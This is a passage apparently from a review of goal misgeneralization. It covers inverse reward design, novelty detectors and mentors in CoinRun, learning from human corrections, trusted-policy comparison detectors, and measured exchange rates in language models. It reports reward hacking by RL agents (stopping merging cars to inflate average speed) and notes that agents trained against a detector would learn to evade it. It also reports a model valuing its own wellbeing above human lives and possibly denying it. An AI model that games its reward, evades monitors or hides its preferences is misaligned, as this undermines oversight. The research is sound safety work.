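
### What the Lavaland experiments tested

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the designer had not thought about. They measured the share of runs in which robots using inverse reward design and worst-case planning entered lava, and compared it with the share for a robot that took the written reward literally.

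In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava. Its posterior included weights that heavily penalized lava, and it avoided lava much more reliably than the robot that took its reward function literally.

Another version used the two terrain sensors that agree in training but disagree about lava, with three features from each. A reward function that relied on one sensor was as likely as one that relied on the other, so the cautious robot entered the disputed cells less often than the literal robot and headed for a target that both sensors recognized.

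The last two versions removed the lava feature. Instead, each terrain produced noisy readings in 50 dimensions. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target, with scores of −0.2, 0.1 and 1 respectively. Many other sets of 50 weights would have produced the same behaviour on these familiar terrains, and some of them gave low scores to readings like those from lava. The robot therefore avoided lava without any concept of it, and the results were close to those with a lava feature. The other version used the classifier that sometimes labelled lava as "target". Those errors made the inference difficult, and so did the need to find a linear reward that explained behaviour based on the classifier's all-or-nothing labels and to work out how uncertain that reward was.

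The results are encouraging, but the test was easy for a cautious robot. Lava was the only new thing on the maps and it was always bad, so a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would have scored well without inferring anything about the designer. The measure also didn't count any extra distance the robot travelled or opportunities it missed. The robot never faced an unfamiliar trade-off between familiar terrains, such as the four-step detour, in any of the four versions. The mathematics covers that case, but the Lavaland results don't show how well the approximations handle it.

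### Too many open questions

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) described the problem that inverse reward design addresses before that method existed. In its example, a system learns from a training set in which happy people are rated highly and suffering people poorly. Nobody thinks to include mechanical figures that imitate happiness. The simplest rule that fits the data may be that human-shaped things that look happy are valuable, so the system could start building such figures. Soares wants the system to find gaps like this in its training data by itself and ask its operators about them, which he calls *ambiguity identification*.

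He also worries that it would ask about the wrong things first. It might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asked whether brains are necessary, the programmers might have lost interest. The disagreement check has the same weakness. If none of the delivery robot's training routes passed a red front door, the weight on red doors could be anything, so the check marks every route past one as open.

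The robot should ask about crossing a flower bed before it asks about passing a red door, because people are much more likely to care about flowers than about the colour of doors they pass. It can't get this order by ranking choices by their worst possible loss, because both losses are unlimited unless someone limits the weights. In inverse reward design, knowledge of what people are likely to care about has to come from the prior, since the training data contain nothing about flower beds or door colours.

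Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, or looking for a compact rule that picks out the important ambiguities. He also notes that a system with a good model of humans may already have enough information to work out that they care more about brains than about breezes. The difficulty is getting it to use that information correctly. This knowledge is much easier to obtain now than in 2015, because language models learn from huge amounts of human writing. But a system still has to apply it to its own uncertainty, and if its prior wrongly dismisses a feature, it won't ask about that feature.

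### When a concept comes apart

So far, the agent has known which features to weigh, but it may also discover new distinctions within a feature it already uses. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on an AI safety podcast, Armstrong calls this *model splintering*, where the features or concepts someone used to define a goal break down as the agent's picture of the world changes. *Concept extrapolation* means carrying the old concept over to the new picture. A car in a new colour is obviously still a car, but the everyday idea of temperature carries over to at least two concepts, one in physics and one in how warm people feel.

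A delivery robot trained with a penalty for crossing anything labelled "lawn" might later get a better map that distinguishes grass from private property. Its concept of a lawn would then have splintered, and it could attach the old penalty to the grass, the property or some mixture of the two. *Reward splintering* occurs when these possible extensions of the reward lead to different choices. If every patch of grass in deployment is still part of someone's front garden, all the extensions lead to the same routes, so the concept has splintered but the reward has not.

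In Armstrong's example, a system learns to reward pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them, but not pictures of unsmiling people with the word "sad". It has no reason to distinguish the face from the word. The difference matters once the system can change the text, because it could then put "happy" on a picture of an unsmiling person. Armstrong and his colleagues turned this into a benchmark in which a system must produce several candidate interpretations of the original reward.

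The number of candidate rules is partly a matter of judgement. Suppose a classifier learns from pictures that show either a 0 above another 0 or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But any curve or stroke in either digit would also be enough to tell the pictures apart, so the training data support hundreds of rules. Armstrong proposes looking at new, unlabelled pictures. If many of them show a 0 above a 1, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, a different distinction is useful.

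This partially answers Soares's worry, since the system can ignore any distinction that never arises in deployment. That answer doesn't cover wind or elevation, which vary almost everywhere. Armstrong admits that no theory guarantees success or rules it out. His mathematical framework is general enough that he can easily build examples where extrapolation works and others where it fails, and he considers the question far more experimental than theoretical.

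### Getting rival hypotheses from a neural network

When the reward is linear in known features, the agent can describe all the compatible weights at once. Training a neural network normally yields only one network, so researchers have to produce the alternatives deliberately.

*Agree to Disagree* (2022) gives a direct way of doing this for classifiers. After training a first model h₁ in the normal way, the method trains a second model h₂ to minimize

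(error of h₂ on the training data) + α · (agreement between h₂ and h₁ on new, unlabelled data)

The number α sets the weight given to disagreement between h₁ and h₂. If h₂ can disagree with h₁ on the new data and still get the training data right, the training labels left open the cases where they disagree. This method needs a separate collection of unfamiliar data, but *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) shows how to train a diverse group of models without one.

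*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the same idea to warn of harmful shifts in the data. It trains classifiers to agree with the known labels on training data and to disagree with the original model's predictions on a sample from deployment. With n deployment examples, it gives disagreement on each one a weight of 1/(n + 1), so all of them together count for slightly less than one training example. This discourages the classifiers from misclassifying a training example in order to disagree on the deployment examples.

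However, a large network can memorize exceptions, so with enough training it can contradict almost any prediction. Finding a rival is therefore weak evidence that a choice is open. The evidence is stronger if the network can be trained to contradict predictions much more easily on deployment data than on fresh data similar to its training data, or if the rival follows a rule that a person would recognize.

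Armstrong and colleagues applied this approach to CoinRun, the platform game in which agents learned to run to the right instead of getting the coin. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin somewhere else, moving mostly to the right and saving images from the first 50 time steps. Their algorithm compared these images with those from training and produced two hypotheses about what was being rewarded, either reaching the right-hand end or getting the coin.

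They turned these into two agents. The "prudent" one maximized the average of the two rewards. For the other, a person looked at one image for each hypothesis and picked the correct one, which gave the agent a single bit of information. It then trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the coin reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
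|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Averages the two hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Learns from a person which hypothesis is right | 71.70% |

The margin over the random policy was 16.20 percentage points, compared with 3.63 for standard training, a clear improvement that Armstrong and colleagues describe as more than fourfold. Even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Some of its gain may also have come from extra practice, since the standard agent had no additional training in levels of the new kind.

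The agent could also explore the new environment before anything depended on its choices, whereas a deployed system such as a delivery robot may have to act the first time it sees a flower bed. The algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily check it, and the paper covers one game with two hypotheses. Two may be too few even for that game, since "move right" and "reach the right-hand end" also called for different behavior in Koch and colleagues' test with the permeable wall.

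### When every hypothesis is wrong

The worst failure of the disagreement check is to pass a wrong choice. If the true objective isn't among the hypotheses, they can all favor the same wrong option, and the agent will take it without hesitation.

Suppose the delivery robot can cross three cells of a lawn or take a 20-step detour. The penalty for each cell is equivalent to between 2 and 6 steps, so the penalty for crossing is at most 18 steps, and crossing is better than the detour under every compatible reward function. But the customers may tolerate one muddy wheel mark and hate a track across the whole lawn. The penalty for three cells would then be much more than three times the penalty for one. No linear reward can represent this, and the approvals provide no evidence about it because they concerned only single cells.

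Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if Lavaland described each terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward on those values would come close to what the designer wanted. Their simple model of the designer also doesn't allow for systematic mistakes, such as always underestimating how much customers care about grass.

Allowing more kinds of reward function leaves more choices open. If a reward function can take any form, it can give a special bonus or penalty to any situation that didn't occur in training, so training settles only choices that exactly repeat ones it included. A useful check therefore depends on assumptions about which objectives are plausible, and not all of those assumptions can come from the training data.

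Worst-case planning has the opposite fault of being too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids lava because it has never seen lava will also avoid a giant pot of gold. The posterior includes weights that make the gold wonderful as well as weights that make it terrible, but the planner uses only the weights that make it terrible. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be an important way to make better use of the posterior.

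### Beyond small grids

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on a simulated ground vehicle in a three-dimensional village. A person drove the vehicle in an area with asphalt and grass, staying almost entirely on the asphalt. The test area also had mud. Each of the three terrains could have a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4³ = 64 possible reward functions, few enough to compute the probability of each.

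For each terrain, they measured how spread out the probabilities of its possible weights were, on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (no information). If the score was 0.99 or higher, the vehicle would use the lowest possible weight. Otherwise, it used the average. They tried the method with a prior that treated weights almost evenly and with a prior based on known preferences between terrains, and compared both with a standard method that learns one set of weights. The figures are averages over five runs:

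| Route | Share of path in mud, standard method | Even prior | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 21% | 6% |
| 2 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The standard method did badly because it left the weight on mud at its starting value of 0, while grass had a negative weight. It therefore ranked mud above grass without any evidence about mud. Avoiding mud had little effect on the other vehicles on the first route but made their paths about 60% longer on the second.

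The uncertainty measure worked less well than the table suggests. With the even prior, mud scored 0.981 and grass 0.974, so the measure barely distinguished terrain the driver had never seen from terrain she had deliberately avoided. Both scores were below 0.99, so the rule for highly uncertain terrain never applied. The vehicle instead used the average weight for mud, which was negative largely because the allowed values ran from −2 to 1, with a midpoint of −0.5. If they had run from −1 to 2, the same method could have given mud a mildly positive weight. The success therefore depended heavily on the choice of range, which reflected a sensible guess that unfamiliar terrain is bad.

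The experiment also left out some difficulties of real driving. The vehicle mapped the area in advance, the simulator gave it the correct label for every terrain, and mud had its own feature from the start. Ellis and colleagues list the need for such a feature as a limitation. The number of reward functions is another obstacle, since ten terrains with four possible weights each would give more than a million combinations. An agent can sample them instead of listing them all, but it may miss the ones that matter.

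Newer work tries to get some of the benefit without computing a posterior. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against the set of all proxy rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward. This is equivalent to ordinary training with an extra penalty term, which makes it more practical for larger systems. The resulting policy performs reasonably well across the set, but it gives no signal when the rewards in the set disagree about a particular choice.

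The explicit version of the check has been applied first to grids with four terrains and then to a simulated vehicle with three terrains and 64 reward functions. The neural-network version has produced two usable hypotheses in one game. The developers of a general-purpose assistant have no comparable list of features and candidate objectives. They can still train several models and compare their choices, but models with the same data and architecture may share a mistaken preference, in which case their agreement would not be evidence that training had settled the choice.

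## Can novel inputs, human corrections or a trusted policy reveal the mismatch?

If all of an agent's candidate objectives share the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else. A detector can flag scenes unlike those in training. Customers can correct the robot when it goes wrong. Developers can compare it with an older policy they trust, or ask people about imagined routes before the robot takes any real ones. Looking for unfamiliar scenes has worked poorly in the game that researchers use most to study goal misgeneralization.

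### How a novelty detector scores a scene

A novelty detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some detectors use the probabilities that a trained policy assigns to actions. If no action gets a high probability, the agent may be in an unfamiliar situation. Other detectors, such as Deep-SVDD, examine the input itself. Deep-SVDD trains a neural network to map ordinary inputs close to a single central point, so an input that lands far from that point gets a high score.

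Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried both kinds on CoinRun. Their agent had the usual training and then played 1,000 levels with the coin moved. At every step it could ask a *mentor*, here a second agent trained on the new levels, to choose its action. The agent scored 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else.

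They set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in training. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest action probability was in the lowest 20% of values seen in training. With this rule, it asked on almost exactly 20% of steps in the new levels, and the rates for other thresholds matched training just as closely. This is a bad sign, because an agent that became less sure of itself when the coin moved would have asked more often.

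Trinh and colleagues tested five measures of hesitation and found no significant difference between them. With each measure, the agent got the coin more often than it did without help, even when it asked for help very rarely. But it mostly asked after reaching the far wall and finding no coin there. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, which was the one real difference from training.

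They then applied Deep-SVDD to the screen image and, separately, to the agent's *latent representation*, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network. The image version did only slightly better than the hesitation measures, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels. The latent version did clearly better. But an agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, did about as well as the Deep-SVDD versions and significantly better than the hesitation measures. The latent detector's requests were spread throughout each level and did not correlate with the appearance of the coin.

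To test whether better timing would help, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs directly on the new levels to decide when the mentor should act. This wouldn't be possible in a real deployment, but both programs did far better than every detector, and better than the mentor playing alone. The program given the screen image gave the mentor control on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program given only the agent's latent representation did so on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to give the mentor control near ledges, where the coin often was.

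The likely explanation is that the agent's latent representation doesn't include the coin, since the agent never needed to track it separately from the wall during training. This fits Koch and colleagues' finding that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to their agent's estimate of future reward. If so, a detector that relies on the agent's representation can't detect that the coin has moved.

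### Asking when a level drags on

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut summarizes a 2026 follow-up that he co-authored with Czempin and colleagues. In this version, once the agent asks for help, the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level. Two simple methods did best. One asks when the highest action probability falls below a threshold, and the other asks at random, with the same probability at every step. Deep-SVDD and an ensemble-based method did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over control.

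Under the fixed-probability rule, the longer a level lasts, the more likely the agent is to have asked the mentor for help. If the probability is 1% per step, the agent has a 39% chance of having asked by step 50 and an 87% chance by step 200. Taking the coin ends the level, so the agent seldom asks when it happens to hit the coin early, and nearly always does when it has run past the coin and is stuck at the wall. If the agent instead decides at the start of the level whether to ask, it uses just as much of the mentor's time on levels it would have solved alone as on levels where it would have got stuck.

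Plaut points out that the rule works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. The agent can waste 200 steps on the wrong goal and still get the coin once the mentor takes over. He suggests changing the game so that the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal, in which case it would die before making many of these late requests. He also calls the success of all the methods moderate at best.

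A timer can help catch a different kind of failure in robots. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tests a monitor that raises an alarm if the robot is barely moving after a time limit. The limit is 20% longer than the time in which three quarters of successful training runs finish, with a minimum of 100 steps. On 400 new runs without any intervention, the monitor caught all 208 failures. It also raised an alarm on 18% of the successful runs, ranging from 3% to 37% depending on the task.

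Those failures were unfinished tasks, and a run that never finishes will exceed any time limit, but a robot that finishes the job in the wrong way may stay within it. The delivery robot crosses the grass because the detour takes longer, so a timer would be more likely to go off when the robot takes the detour than when it ruins the lawn.

It is unclear how far the CoinRun results extend to other settings. The game is a standard illustration of goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the moved coin as its example. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than most detectors were designed for, so detectors may do better when the change is more obvious. *YRC-Bench* (2025) covers a wider range, with 19 environments, 11 of them from the same family of games as CoinRun. Its experts are programs, though, so unlike people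 they don't get tired or bored when asked questions.

### When the scene looks familiar

A better detector would still miss some mismatches, because the trade-off can change without producing any unusual scenes. When the covered market becomes crowded more often, the robot has still seen every scene many times before, so a detector that scores one scene at a time would flag nothing. It would have to keep records over many trips and compare the proportion of crowded scenes with that in training. Even this comparison would show only that crowds had become more common, not whether customers mind the robot pushing through them.

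The four-step detour is just as hard to spot. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term *goal-environment ambiguity* for such cases, in which two goals matched throughout training. If the alarm threshold were low enough to catch the detour, the alarm would also go off at every harmless novelty, such as a red front door.

An agent's confidence in its own choice has a similar weakness. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model gives its chosen answer helps predict whether that answer is correct. This holds even for chat models, whose probabilities are unreliable as literal estimates of accuracy, and the effect is stronger in more capable models. But these questions have correct answers, which a model may have had a chance to learn. The delivery robot's training contained no answer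 for the four-step detour, and a robot that learned to treat each cell of grass as equal to 3 steps has no reason to be unsure about it.

### Corrections that no candidate objective explains

Customers can object to a route that looks ordinary to the robot. Most methods that learn from such corrections treat them as evidence about *which* candidate objective is right. This is a problem when none of the candidates is right. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot carrying a cup. A person pushes its arm down to keep the cup close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate objectives includes distance from the table. An ordinary learning method would pick whichever candidate fits the push least badly, and the robot could change its behaviour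 in an unrelated way.

Bobu and colleagues have the robot also estimate how well it understands the person. Let u be the person's input, θ a candidate objective and C_θ(u) the cost of the resulting movement under that objective. The robot assumes that

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · C_θ(u))

As in inverse reward design, β measures how closely the person's behaviour follows the objective, and β = 0 means the behaviour is random. The robot starts with a range of possible values for β, rather than a fixed one, and updates its beliefs about β and θ together after every correction. If no candidate θ explains the correction well, a low β becomes the best explanation. At a low β, a correction is about equally likely under every candidate, so the robot learns little about θ from it. Bobu and colleagues call this estimate of β the robot's *situational confidence*.

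Suppose the delivery robot assigns equal probability to a cell of grass being worth 3 steps or 5. It can cross the grass, take a four-step detour, or take an eight-step loop behind the houses. A customer stops it from crossing and sends it along one of the other routes. One version of the robot fixes β at 1, and the other initially assigns equal probability to β being 1 or 0.

| Route the customer picks | Belief that grass is worth 5 steps, β fixed | Same belief, β estimated | Belief that β = 1 |
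|---|---|---|---|
| four-step detour | 73% | 64% | 60% |
| eight-step loop | 73% | 51% | 3% |

The robot with a fixed β draws the same conclusion in both cases, because both routes avoid the grass. But a customer who cared only about grass and distance would almost certainly have chosen the shorter detour. Perhaps this customer also wants to keep the robot away from a bedroom window, which isn't in its list of features. After the eight-step loop, the robot that estimates β barely changes its estimate of how much she cares about grass, but the probability it assigns to understanding her falls from 50% to 3%, which can serve as a warning.

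Bobu and colleagues applied the method to a robot arm with seven joints, using people's demonstrations of how the arm should move. They also developed a version that runs in close to real time and tested it in a user study where people physically corrected the arm. They describe the results as promising, but the experiments covered only motion planning with a few features. They also say that estimating confidence doesn't stop the robot from learning the right objective when its candidates include it. Estimating confidence does slow learning slightly in the delivery example, where one sensible correction raises the belief in 5 steps to 64% instead of 73%.

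They acknowledge the more basic limitation that the robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise in the person's input. The delivery robot could do even worse. If the four-step detour were also the quiet route, the customer might choose it because of the bedroom window and not care about grass at all. The robot would become more confident that it understood her, and wrongly conclude that grass matters more. Giving the robot a richer set of candidates makes this kind of accidental fit more common. According to Bobu and colleagues, the only solution is much more human input, so that eventually no single candidate can explain all of it.

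Low confidence also doesn't show what went wrong. The customer might have made a mistake or changed her mind, or she might care about something the robot can't represent. Suppose that after a drought she values a cell of grass at ten steps, and insists on an eight-step detour when the only alternative is to cross the grass. A robot that considers only values of 3 and 5 steps would attribute her behaviour mostly to noise and raise its belief in 5 from 50% to 52%, learning almost nothing from a very informative correction. It would do better to treat the drop in confidence as a reason to ask her, as well as to learn slowly.

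### Comparing the agent with a trusted policy

Developers may already have a policy that people have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily the best possible. If a new policy behaves very differently, it may be following a different objective. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses this idea to test detectors of such policies.

They began by writing nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They sorted the flaws into three classes:

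- *Misweighting* means that the reward includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes.
- An *ontological* error measures a consideration in the wrong way, such as using average speed in place of average commuting time.
- A *scope* error measures the right thing in too small an area, such as traffic speed only near a junction.

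Misweighting is the purest case of a wrong exchange rate, and it was often harmless. When Pan and colleagues trained models of increasing size, true performance fell under four of the five other rewards but only one of the four misweighted ones, which had a small penalty for changing lanes. Training time also mattered. In the Atari game, too small a penalty for jerky movement did no damage as models grew, but longer training eventually lowered the true score.

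Some of the failures appeared suddenly as models got larger. In one traffic simulation, cars had to merge onto a motorway and the reward was average speed. Smaller models let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the slip road, which left the passengers stuck but kept the average speed high because the many cars already on the motorway could keep moving fast. Pan and colleagues saw four abrupt changes of this kind, and trends in the smaller models' performance gave little warning of them.

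The researchers then tested whether a detector could find the bad policies without access to the true reward. One of them labelled policies acceptable or problematic according to their true scores, and the test excluded ambiguous ones. For each task, a small or medium-sized model served as the trusted policy. The detector lets the unknown policy run and, at regular intervals, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the same situation. It then takes either the mean of these differences or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

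The results below show how often a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. Both columns measure difference using the Hellinger distance.

| Task and type of error | Problematic policies | Mean difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
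| Bottleneck traffic, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Merging traffic, scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, ontological | 7 of 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Epidemic, ontological | 6 of 13 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The mean did well on wrong weights, but the comparison covered only seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones. These make 21 pairs, and 81.0% means that the detector ranked 17 of them correctly. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of problems caught. For misweighting in merging traffic, all the detectors scored 0.824. A detector that flagged all ten policies would get the same score, so the evidence that this method can pick out wrong weights is weaker than the percentages suggest.

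Each detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and a developer who doesn't know what type of error to expect can't tell which detector to use. The delivery robot shows why the choice matters. If the new robot values a cell of grass at 3 steps and the trusted one at 5, they behave identically until they reach a four-step detour. A single disagreement in a hundred steps hardly changes the mean but greatly changes the range, while slight differences at every step do the opposite.

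A comparison also can't show which of the two policies is wrong. A new robot that has correctly learned to spare the grass looks just as unusual as one that has wrongly learned to trample it. If the trusted robot was trained on the same approvals and also ended up at 3 steps, both will cross. The trusted policy's choices may be meaningless in places that only the new policy visits, such as a flower bed, because nobody checked them there.

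The test was also easier than deployment in that the problematic policies had been trained on the flawed rewards and had learned to exploit them thoroughly. If a policy behaves well in training and diverges only in a new environment, the detector has no difference to detect until the policy is in that environment. Pan and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid behaviour that a detector flags, but warn that the agents would then learn to evade the detector, so it would have to be robust to such attempts.

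### Asking about behaviour that hasn't happened

Developers can also look for a wrong objective before the robot acts on it. They have the system generate hypothetical routes, ask people to rate them, and use the ratings to correct its reward function. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy et al., 2019) describes a method of this kind. It uses a learned model of the environment to generate situations and picks the ones where a person's rating should be most useful.

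Asking about the behaviour that the learned reward function rates highest is a direct way to find false positives, bad outcomes that the function rates as good. Suppose the robot's reward function contains an accidental bonus for trampling flowers, which no correction in training could have revealed. If the robot searches for the imaginary route with the highest reward, it will find one that runs through the neighbourhood's flower beds. A customer could reject this route at a glance, before the robot damages any real flowers. Asking about the lowest-rated routes finds harmless behaviour that the robot avoids for no reason.

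Developers can also use such questions to settle a choice that the compatible reward functions leave open. A customer who sees a picture of the four-step detour can say which route she prefers. Her answer narrows the value of avoiding a cell of grass from between 2 and 6 steps to either 2 to 4 or 4 to 6.

However, the system can only ask about situations it can generate. If its model of the neighbourhood comes from streets without flowers, it may never generate a flower bed. Its pictures may also be unrealistic in ways that affect the answers. Rating a generated route takes a person's time, so the system has to concentrate on cases that are likely to matter. Otherwise it could spend weeks asking about wind patterns, as Soares worried. People may also answer carelessly when nothing is at stake, or judge a clip by what they expect to follow it, which is the confusion of means with ends that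 Marklund and colleagues analysed.

### Which cases each source would catch

The delivery robot's difficult cases call for different kinds of evidence:

| Case | Novelty detector | Customer's correction | Trusted policy | Question in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step detour on familiar ground | very unlikely | yes, if she objects to the route | only if it values grass differently | yes |
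| First flower bed | yes, if its inputs distinguish flowers | yes, though the robot may misread the reason | only if someone has checked it near flowers | yes, if the system can imagine flowers |
| Market crowded more often | only by comparing many trips | yes, if she sees the crowd | only if its rewards for crowds differ | yes, if it asks about crowds separately |
| Customers change their minds after a drought | no | yes | no, if it predates the drought | only if someone asks again |

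Corrections cover the most cases, but they usually arrive after the robot has started to do something wrong. A late correction is acceptable for a wheel mark on a lawn but useless for damage that nobody can repair. Corrections also depend on someone watching, and a customer who comes home to an undamaged lawn has no reason to complain that the robot took a needlessly long route. Asking questions in advance avoids the damage, but the answers can become outdated.

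For irreversible choices, developers therefore need to do most of their checking before deployment, using imagined routes and comparisons in simulation. Novelty detectors and timers can then provide another alarm with little extra effort, but the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the robot's priorities are right. Corrections are still necessary even if all the earlier checks succeed, because they can reveal a change of mind that nobody thought to ask about.

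## Do today's models keep the same exchange rates when the setting changes?

Designers can read a delivery robot's exchange rates off the weights in its reward function. A language model has no such list, so researchers have to estimate its exchange rates from its choices. In 2026, several groups tested whether these estimates stay the same when the setting changes. The models' broad priorities mostly stayed the same, but the rates between particular outcomes often changed a lot.

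### Estimating a rate from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed the method that most of this work uses or disputes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and showed pairs of them to 23 language models. Each model had to pick the outcome it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated each comparison in both orders, because the order can affect the answer, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

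They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain these choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The function Φ turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. It gives 50% if there is no gap, 84% if the gap equals the square root below it, and 98% if it is twice that square root.

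To get exchange rates, they included different amounts of the same good, such as different numbers of lives saved in one country, and fitted a curve for each good X:

U(N units of X) = a · ln N + b

The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of the amounts at which their curves reach the same utility. Suppose both curves have a = 1, but b is 2.3 higher for the second good. One unit of the second good is then worth about ten units of the first, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If the gap in b shrinks to 1.6, the rate falls to about five to one. A fairly small change in the fitted utilities can therefore halve an exchange rate.

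The answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly. They found that larger models' choices fit a single set of utilities better, and concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. But they asked their questions outside of any task, whereas people usually use language models for tasks.

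### The same outcomes in five settings

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, presented such comparisons as part of a writing task. The model had to choose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The researchers set the task in a line before the options and told the model to reason within that task in a line after them. The model could write up to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering. In a fifth, neutral setting, it received only the question. The researchers never told it to play a different character.

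The researchers used 50 outcomes from six areas: human lives in seven world regions, money, animals, powers for AI systems, world events such as nuclear war, and the model's own survival. Each of the five models compared every pair of outcomes 20 times in each setting, for a total of 122,500 choices per model. They then fitted a separate set of utilities for each setting.

The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings. The average correlation between the rankings in two settings was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. The ranks of individual outcomes were less stable. The first column of figures below shows how often an outcome's rank differed significantly between two settings, across all outcomes and pairs of settings. The second shows the share of outcomes whose rank differed between at least two settings. For the third, the researchers divided the largest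 exchange rate between each pair of outcomes across the five settings by the smallest.

| Model | Significant differences in rank | Outcomes affected | Median change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0% | 44% | 1.69 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 60% | 2.15 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 17.6% | 60% | 2.49 times |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.4% | 70% | 2.33 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.0% | 70% | 3.68 times |
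| Average | 21.9% | 60.8% | 2.47 times |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and the smallest Llama model was the least sensitive, so greater capability did not make models more consistent here. Trade-offs involving animals and human lives shifted most often, and those involving world events shifted least. In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. It did so in two regions in the video script and in none in the other settings.

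At the median, the largest of five estimates of the rate between lives and money was 1.89 times the smallest. Trhlik and colleagues take this to mean that the monetary value of a life can nearly double with the setting, but noise alone would produce some gap between the largest and smallest estimates. The average change between two settings was smaller, about 1.37 times. The researchers calculated each rate by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing the utility of saving a life by the utility of receiving $1 million or $100 million. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, as in the curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, the corresponding change in dollars would be larger than 1.89 times.

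Dividing utilities also gives erratic results when the second outcome is close to "no change", because the divisor is close to zero. This may explain why the rates for a tenth of all pairs changed by a factor of more than about 22. The median is a better measure of how much rates moved.

Random variation in the answers is unlikely to explain all of this. In a companion experiment, the same five models ranked 15 countries on traits such as life expectancy or having "better vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting produced a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's output. This experiment did not test exchange rates, though.

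### Why a ranking can hold while the rates move

A ranking depends only on which outcome comes first, while an exchange rate depends on how far apart the outcomes are. The delivery robot shows the difference. Suppose one version of the robot treats a cell of grass as equal to 3 steps, and another treats it as equal to 5:

| What the route costs | Cost if grass is worth 3 steps | Cost if grass is worth 5 steps |
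|---|---|---|
| one extra step | 1 | 1 |
| one cell of grass | 3 | 5 |
| ten extra steps | 10 | 10 |
| four cells of grass | 12 | 20 |

Both versions rank these four costs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. But their exchange rates differ by two thirds, and they make opposite choices at the four-step detour.

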